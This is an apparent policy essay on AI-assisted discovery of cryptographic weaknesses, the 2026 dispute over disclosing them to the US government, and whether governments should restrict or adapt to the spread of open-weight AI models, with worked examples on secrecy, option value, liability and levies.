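*NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports the NSA's January deadline, and Cybersecurity Dive reports two White House deadlines that also affect government contractors. The earlier date is for key establishment, which makes sense because every month of delay adds to the traffic that adversaries can store. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) gives NIST's dates, and EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026) summarises them. The UK and the EU also aim to finish most of the transition by 2035, and to change important systems by about 2030 or 2031.

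These dates may soon be outdated. According to Soghoian, NIST (2026) told organisations on 3 December 2026 to speed up and promised a stricter timetable.

Post-quantum cryptography has been adopted fastest where a few companies control the software. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, reported in October 2025 that more than half of the human traffic it handled used post-quantum key establishment. Most of those users got it through an automatic browser update. Public websites still barely used post-quantum signatures, and companies may need to change their internal systems one by one.

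The new methods could also have weaknesses. A hybrid key exchange guards against this by combining an old method with a new one, so that an adversary has to break both. Ivezic (2026), in *NIST IR 8547 Final*, reports that NIST has confirmed how such combinations can meet federal requirements. Organisations can also build systems that let them switch methods without replacing the equipment, which protects future messages even if nobody knows which method will fail next.

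AI can help by finding weak cryptographic methods before people depend on them. In July 2026, Anthropic published weaknesses that Claude Mythos Preview had helped find, including in a proposed post-quantum signature scheme. None affected systems in use, so publishing them exposed nobody and warned anyone considering the scheme. That month, Willison (2026) quoted the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thought there could be no better time for AI to become good at this work because the world was already changing its encryption.

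### The December 2026 dispute

Deciding what to publish is harder when a weakness affects encryption that people already use. On 2 December 2026, ONCD, NSA, and CISA, three US government bodies that deal with cybersecurity, announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat" to it. Paoletto (2026) reports in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that the NSA told operators of national security systems to move to post-quantum methods faster, and that eight technology companies supported the call.

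The government had also privately tried to slow the research. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the companies had been talking to the government since the summer, and that officials asked them to pause, partly because China might steal the work. VandeHei was unsure whether all of them had paused. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story published by Geo News, cites two anonymous sources who say Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all paused at the NSA's request. One says Anthropic's work had been on hold since October. The NSA did not respond to Reuters' request for comment.

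The same sources say the NSA is considering stricter rules. People in the AI industry would need US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, and the agency would see any significant code-breaking results first. It is unclear whether the rules would be compulsory or who would enforce them.

In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models helping people develop new attacks, but did not mention a pause. They planned to move their own systems to post-quantum encryption by mid-2027, years earlier than they had previously intended.

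The companies cited Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer who had published *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) the day before. In it, she supports careful disclosure when a discovery threatens encryption in use, because defenders need time to judge it and respond, but she opposes slowing the research itself. People trust an encryption method because many experts have tried to break it and failed, so stopping friendly experts leaves weaknesses for others to find. She also doubts that anyone can keep mathematical discoveries inside one country or a few companies. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though her argument doesn't depend on which products people buy.

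OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was more sympathetic, saying on a podcast that it was right for the government to decide how such sensitive work was done and who saw the results. One argument for pausing the research is that nobody can steal a discovery that hasn't been made. If a laboratory can't protect its results from a foreign intelligence service, further research might help that service more than it helps defenders.

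A pause still has drawbacks. One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic had lost nearly two months to it, when Chinese models were by some estimates only 90 days behind American ones. The other said that some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own work if the government classified it.

### What does secrecy buy if others can find the same thing?

Keeping a weakness secret can give people time to change their encryption, but only if they know they need to. If a company hides the weakness and warns nobody, people keep using the weak method, and an adversary who later finds the weakness can read everything they have recorded in the meantime.

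How long a secret lasts depends on how many others are looking. If n groups each have a chance q of finding the same result in a given month, independently of one another, the chance that none of them has found it after t months is:

(1 − q)^(n × t)

If each group looking for a flaw has a 5% chance of finding it in any month, the flaw has a 74% chance of staying secret for six months when one group is looking, but only 21% when five are. The 5% rate is invented, and nobody has published a real rate for discoveries like these. Two companies found weaknesses within months of each other, which suggests that rediscovery could be quick, but they have not said that the weaknesses were the same.

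An American pause doesn't stop foreign groups from looking for flaws. Soghoian told Reuters that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math", which is a strong objection to a long pause but a weaker one to hiding a particular result for a few months. Even if a Chinese developer will have an equally capable model in 90 days, that time is useful if defenders move quickly.

The table shows how much traffic would move to new encryption before an adversary found the weakness, if a fixed share of the remaining traffic moved each month.

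| Share moved each month | Secret lasts 3 months | Secret lasts 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 12% | 22% |
| 10% | 27% | 47% |

In this example, making the change at 10% a month instead of 4% protects more traffic than keeping the secret for twice as long. It also depends less on what foreign researchers do.

Secrecy can slow the response to a flaw. By 4 December, the government had not said which methods were affected, so a bank couldn't tell which of its systems to change first. In its guidance, the NSA listed several methods to remove from the most sensitive government networks but did not say whether any had a new weakness. Soghoian fears a rushed, expensive upgrade that breaks important systems, and cites a recent outage at the Federal Aviation Administration as a warning about hurried network changes.

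The government could probably help more without revealing how to exploit anything, by telling operators which methods to replace first and which can wait. Naming a method would also tell adversaries where to look, but many already study every common method, and operators need the names to set priorities.

Who decides whether to disclose a flaw also matters, because the NSA protects American communications but gains from weaknesses in other people's. If it sees every discovery first, it could keep one secret to use it, leaving the public exposed. Bloomberg reported in 2014 that the agency had known about the Heartbleed flaw for at least two years and used it, which the NSA denied. The US government has a process for weighing whether to disclose software flaws, but Soghoian argues that this process favours secrecy and probably doesn't cover weaknesses in the mathematics of encryption. He wants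 people outside the intelligence agencies to take part in these decisions.

Coordinated disclosure of software flaws usually has a deadline, often 90 days. Secrecy about a weakness in an encryption method could have a time limit too, but replacing the method takes far longer than 90 days. Instead of a fixed deadline, a group that includes independent cryptographers might review the secrecy every few months. The group could release more detail as important systems switched to a new method, or immediately if there were signs that someone else had found the weakness.

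## Should governments plan for spread or try to prevent it?

Governments can try to stop a dangerous AI capability from spreading, prepare people for its spread, or do both. Prevention matters most when an attack could kill many people before defenders could respond. Preparation is useful even then, because prevention may fail. Most people who favour one approach accept some of the other. They disagree mainly about whether governments should ever forbid developers from publishing a model's weights, and about who should pay for defences if governments allow publication.

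### Reducing the harm from a given amount of spread

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from an AI capability without changing the capability or how far it spreads. Climate policymakers similarly distinguish between cutting emissions and preparing for the warming that happens anyway.

Suppose a criminal uses AI to write emails that trick a company's staff into revealing their passwords. The company could make this harder to attempt by hiding its staff's contact details, and the police could make it riskier by prosecuting offenders. Bernardi and colleagues call such measures avoidance. Defence makes the attempt less likely to succeed, for example through staff training and limits on who can open sensitive files. Remedy reduces the damage after the criminal gets in. For example, if the company has put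 false documents on its servers, a buyer of the stolen files can't tell which to trust.

Adaptation works whether a developer published the model, a thief leaked it or a foreign company built its own. Limits on a capability get harder to enforce as costs fall, which is also why Toner wants defenders to use the preparation window. In 2020, OpenAI's language model GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million of computing to train. Two years later, another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. Limits can also block good uses, since a model that knows no virology can't help medical students with the subject either.

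Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge that adaptation can be slow. Governments took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood. Some harm may also be permanent even if it goes unchecked only briefly. Bernardi and colleagues therefore want adaptation to complement controls on AI, and recommend staged releases to give people more time to adapt.

### Resilience without extraordinary powers

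Sayash Kapoor, who led the 2024 paper on open foundation models, and Arvind Narayanan are more sceptical of restrictions. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they call a government intervention more extraordinary the more it does any of the following: restrict an activity before anyone has demonstrated harm, burden people who aren't responsible for the misuse, or bypass normal lawmaking. They want stronger justification for more extraordinary interventions, but don't reject them all.

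They argue that a policy of preventing spread would have to keep expanding. To keep a capability from everyone who might misuse it, a government would need to restrict open-weight models, then access to capable hosted ones. If the country relied on those restrictions alone, one cheaper training method could remove most of its protection at once. They also cite the US government's attempts to restrict encryption software, including a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations reversed the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

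For software flaws, Kapoor and Narayanan point to older tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program many unusual inputs to see what makes it fail. Fuzzers have long found flaws at a scale no person could match. Although anyone can download them, they became important tools for defenders.

Kapoor and Narayanan concede that hospitals, schools and power grids could be at real risk from AI-assisted attacks, and that governments have done little to make them more resilient. This is a serious weakness in their position, because resilience measures protect people only if someone funds them. Even Project Glasswing found flaws much faster than people could fix them.

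### Keeping dangerous capabilities from rogue actors

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) recommends letting a technology spread freely if it helps defenders more than attackers, and restricting it if it helps attackers more and could cause a catastrophe. If the harm would only be local, the paper treats the choice as debatable.

Hendrycks and colleagues put biological weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure in the restricted group. A new pathogen could spread faster than scientists could develop a vaccine. Water and power companies may leave flaws unrepaired for years because they can't shut down their systems or because the software's maker no longer exists. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser, is easier to defend. This difference may explain part of their disagreement with Kapoor and Narayanan,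 since fuzzers help most when someone can repair the flaws they find.

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to track advanced chips and help developers protect weights from terrorists and insiders. They would still let virologists use a model's sensitive functions after proving a legitimate need. They also propose an international ban on publishing the weights of any model with the skills of an expert virologist. They think publication could be far worse than theft by a rival superpower, because terrorists are much more likely than governments to make biological weapons.

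The case for prevention is strongest in biology, where a mistake could be catastrophic and a vaccine may take a year. It is weaker for hacking. Open-weight models are only months behind closed ones, so a ban on publishing them would have to cover developers in several countries to give defenders much more time than they already have.

Özcan and colleagues would apply a similar rule to all advanced models. They think developers should publish weights only if they have credible evidence that they can effectively reduce the risks. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, which is reasonable because nobody can undo the release. But "credible" and "effectively" are vague, so a lot depends on who judges the evidence. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei (2026) calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and prefers testing to a ban.

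### Does restriction move the risk out of sight?

*The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that restrictions push people towards unsupervised tools unless they have a supervised alternative. It cites a 2025 survey by Gartner, a research company, in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using banned AI tools. It also cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips in under a year.

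These examples show that people evade restrictions, but they don't show how much harm returns by another route, so they fit a displacement of 0.2 as well as one of 0.8. An employee who uses a banned chatbot to write a report isn't attacking anyone, and $160 million of smuggled chips could be a large or small share of what smugglers would have bought without enforcement.

Even so, the paper's suggestion of supervised alternatives is useful. If a government restricted the weights of a very capable biology model, it could offer university laboratories cheap access to a monitored, hosted version. Fewer scientists would then have a reason to look for an unofficial copy, so investigators would have fewer people to watch.

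### What is waiting worth?

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) studied a similar choice about land. An owner who preserves an ancient forest can still clear it later, but can't restore it once it is cleared. Preserving it for now therefore has extra value, which economists call quasi-option value, if the owner might learn more about what the forest is worth.

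The same reasoning applies to publishing a model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a release yields benefits of 10 in each of two periods. The model has a 30% chance of being dangerous, in which case it does 60 of harm in the second period. A developer that waited until then would know whether the model is dangerous.

| Choice | If the model is safe (70%) | If it is dangerous (30%) | Average |
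|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 20 | 20 − 60 = −40 | 2 |
| Wait, then publish only if safe | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| Release now in a form the developer can withdraw | 20 | 10 | 17 |
| Publish now, and later protection halves the harm | 20 | 20 − 30 = −10 | 11 |

Waiting is worth 7, because the developer gives up the first period's benefit but avoids the harm. Publishing now is worth 2 and never publishing is worth 0, so a simple cost-benefit analysis that compares only those two options would recommend publishing now. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* defines the value of waiting as its advantage over the best choice someone could commit to today, which here is 7 − 2 = 5.

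Waiting has value only if the developer learns from it. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) makes this point about the original model and adds that the result does not depend on a dislike of risk. In the example, a developer that learned nothing would do best to publish now. A developer that waited and then published regardless of what it learned would do worst, with 10 − 18 = −8. A staged release without a stopping rule, such as Z.ai's two-week delay for GLM-5.3, risks this outcome.

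The developer doesn't need perfect tests. If the tests catch 80% of dangerous models and never raise a false alarm, waiting is worth 4, which is still more than publishing now. The tests have to catch at least two thirds of dangerous models for waiting to be worthwhile.

### How each side can use the example

People who favour prevention can point out that 7 is more than 2, and that a release the developer can withdraw is worth far more than either. Hosting a model comes close to such a release, as long as nobody steals the weights. The developer could host the model in the first period and publish the weights in the second only if the model proved safe.

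Open weights can be more useful than a hosted model, but publishing them immediately instead of hosting first would be justified only if they yielded about 21.5 per period, more than twice as much as the hosted model.

Supporters of adaptation can reply that if later protection halves the harm, publishing now is worth 11 and waiting is worth 7. Open weights would then need to yield only about 14.6 per period to beat hosting first. But protection has to prevent at least 28% of the harm for publishing now to match waiting. In the earlier worked cases, a policy that started three months late prevented about 15% of the harm when exposure fell quickly and 29% when it stayed level. Publishing now would be worth 4.8 in the first case and 7.3 in the second. Moderately effective protection can therefore justify a release that threatens new people every year, but not one that does most of its harm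 in the first few months.

The answer also depends on the 30% chance of danger. If that chance is below 20%, publishing now is better than waiting, even without later protection. The OECD describes a study of forests in Costa Rica in which quasi-option value mattered much less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth. Similarly, better estimates of how likely and serious misuse is may help a government more than a more elaborate theory of waiting.

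Opponents of regulation can also use the argument about waiting. The OECD notes that climate policy involves two kinds of irreversibility, because nobody can recover money spent on cutting emissions or easily reverse the warming. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) warn that regulations are hard to change once adopted. They want governments to avoid strict rules for now but spend heavily on the experts, testing and legal powers needed to act well later.

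This is good advice about permanent laws, but a government that waits to regulate also loses options if developers publish dangerous models in the meantime. Temporarily delaying a particular model's release would avoid both problems. If the delay ends automatically unless testers find a serious danger, an unnecessary restriction is much easier to correct than a dangerous release.

### What if a rival publishes anyway?

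Suppose a rival is certain to publish an equally capable model at the start of the second period. The public then gets that period's benefit of 10 and an expected harm of 18 whatever the first developer does. Waiting is worth −8 and publishing now is worth 2, because waiting gives up the first period's benefit without preventing any of the harm.

If the rival is only likely to publish, the value of waiting is:

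7 − 15 × (chance that the rival publishes)

Waiting is better than publishing now if that chance is below one in three. This condition is hard to meet when several developers are close to the frontier.

Even when a rival is certain to release, waiting can be worthwhile if defenders use the time. In the example, they would have to prevent more than 56% of the harm, assuming that an immediate release would have left them no time to prevent any. The first developer's tests might also persuade the rival to hold back, but only if the rival knows the results. A developer that finds a danger should therefore at least tell its competitors and their governments.

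Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that most capable open-weight models come from China and wants the United States to make building safer ones a national priority. Safer American models might reduce accidents among ordinary users, but they would do less to prevent deliberate misuse, because a criminal can still choose the model with the weakest safeguards.

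Chinese developers may not publish everything. In July 2026 Xi Jinping called for openness in AI but also for "security and controllability". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, reads this as a sign that the government has not yet decided how to balance the two. An agreement limited to models that could help terrorists make a pathogen seems more realistic than one on open weights in general, since neither government would gain from a biological attack.

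### Does planning for spread excuse careless releases?

A developer might take less care if it expects others to deal with the consequences, a problem economists call moral hazard. In the example, suppose the developer receives all the benefits and the public suffers all the harm. The developer gains 20 by publishing now and at most 10 by waiting, so it publishes, even though waiting would be better for everyone else.

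If the developer had to pay for all the harm, it would compare 2 with 7 and wait. It would still wait if it had to pay for three quarters of the harm, but not if it had to pay for half.

Public defences make the problem harder. Suppose taxpayers spend 5 on protection that halves the harm. Even a fully liable developer would then publish, because its own gain is 11. But subtracting the cost of the protection leaves society with only 6, less than the 7 from waiting. The developer would wait if it also had to pay for the protection.

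One safeguard is to count only defences that already work by the time a developer decides whether to publish. A plan to repair hospital software next year should not make a release this year look safer. Governments can also prepare for spread without promising that their preparations will make any particular release acceptable, just as a city can fund a fire brigade and still punish arson.

Liability gives developers a more direct reason to be careful. Hendrycks and colleagues propose presuming that a developer is partly responsible if someone uses its AI to cause serious harm. This would help victims of deliberate misuse, for whom the EU's new product liability rules may do little. But liability has little effect on a developer with no assets in the victim's country, and a pandemic could cost far more than any company owns.

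Some proposals would reduce liability instead. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a safe harbour for open weights. A safe harbour protects people from certain legal claims if they meet certain conditions, so its effect on safety depends on those conditions. Requiring outside testing before release could encourage developers to take care, but requiring only a published policy would probably weaken their incentive to do so.

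### What about people who are already exposed?

A government that concentrates on preventing future exposure may neglect people who are already exposed. A rule against new uploads doesn't help a woman whose classmates already have a model that makes fake sexual images of her. She had no say in the model's release, and it seems unfair to then deny her help because helping her prevents fewer cases per pound spent.

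Focusing on people not yet exposed makes sense because a late policy can often help them most, but that doesn't justify withholding help that would still work for people already exposed. When new exposures fall quickly, as in the first worked case, a policy that ignored people already exposed would eventually miss nearly all the harm it could still prevent. Many measures, such as limits on face searches, help both groups.

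Sometimes a government has to choose between preventing new harm and helping existing victims. Suppose the same money could prevent 100 new cases of image abuse or help 80 existing victims get images removed. If officials always choose the larger number, the 80 may never get help. Setting aside a fixed share of the budget for existing victims would avoid this, but how large that share should be is a moral judgement.

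Existing victims also have a claim to compensation. Bernardi and colleagues note that compensation can leave someone no worse off overall, as when a worker who loses a job to AI receives more than the lost wages. Full compensation is much less plausible for sexual abuse or a permanent loss of privacy. Lawsuits over scraped faces have produced very little money per person, and orders to delete a trained model pay the victims nothing.

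A compensation fund could help people who can't find anyone to sue. The United States has an oil spill fund that can pay for damage when the polluter is unknown or doesn't pay. Oil companies have financed much of it through a tax on each barrel. An AI fund could similarly compensate victims of anonymous uploaders. It would suit deepfakes better than hacking, because a victim can show a fake image but may be unable to prove that an intruder used AI.

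### Who should pay for the defences?

Planning for spread can shift the expense and work of defence from the developers who profit from AI to taxpayers, hospitals and volunteer programmers. Some of its supporters present this as an advantage. Kapoor and Narayanan write that resilience "does not impose costs on AI companies", and Winter and Bullock expect their own plan to cost taxpayers a great deal and AI companies almost nothing. Companies may resist such policies less, but a developer that pays nothing for defences has less reason to avoid releases that make them necessary.

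Governments can reasonably spend public money on defences that people would need anyway. Vaccine stockpiles also help against natural outbreaks, and repaired software resists attackers who don't use AI. Bernardi and colleagues cite two US government research agencies that funded work on protecting infrastructure because they expected AI to get better at finding flaws. The government would have struggled to charge any one developer for that work, since the threat came from the whole industry.

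Sharing the work can also reduce the cost. Another essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute gives the example of companies and outside organisations using common infrastructure to find child sexual abuse material. This is cheaper than each company building its own system, and it has made the companies more accountable. Small hosting sites could benefit in the same way from a shared list of banned models.

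Developers already pay for some defences. Kapoor and Narayanan call Project Glasswing and OpenAI's cybersecurity grants important but insufficient on their own. Most of what Anthropic promised for Glasswing was free use of its model, which helps people find flaws but does not pay maintainers to repair them. Both programmes are voluntary, so a company could end its support when profits fall.

A compulsory levy would be more dependable. Governments could charge it only on models above a certain level of dangerous capability, so that a student who publishes a harmless model would pay nothing. They could spend the money on repairs to open-source software, new equipment for small hospitals and a compensation fund.

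A levy collected from developers would miss foreign companies that give their weights away. Khawam points out that the largest models still need computing power after publication. Governments could therefore charge the inference providers and cloud companies that run the models. A US provider would then pay for serving Kimi K3 just as it would for an American model of similar ability. People who run small models at home would not pay the levy, so governments would still have to pay for defences against much of the harm those models do.
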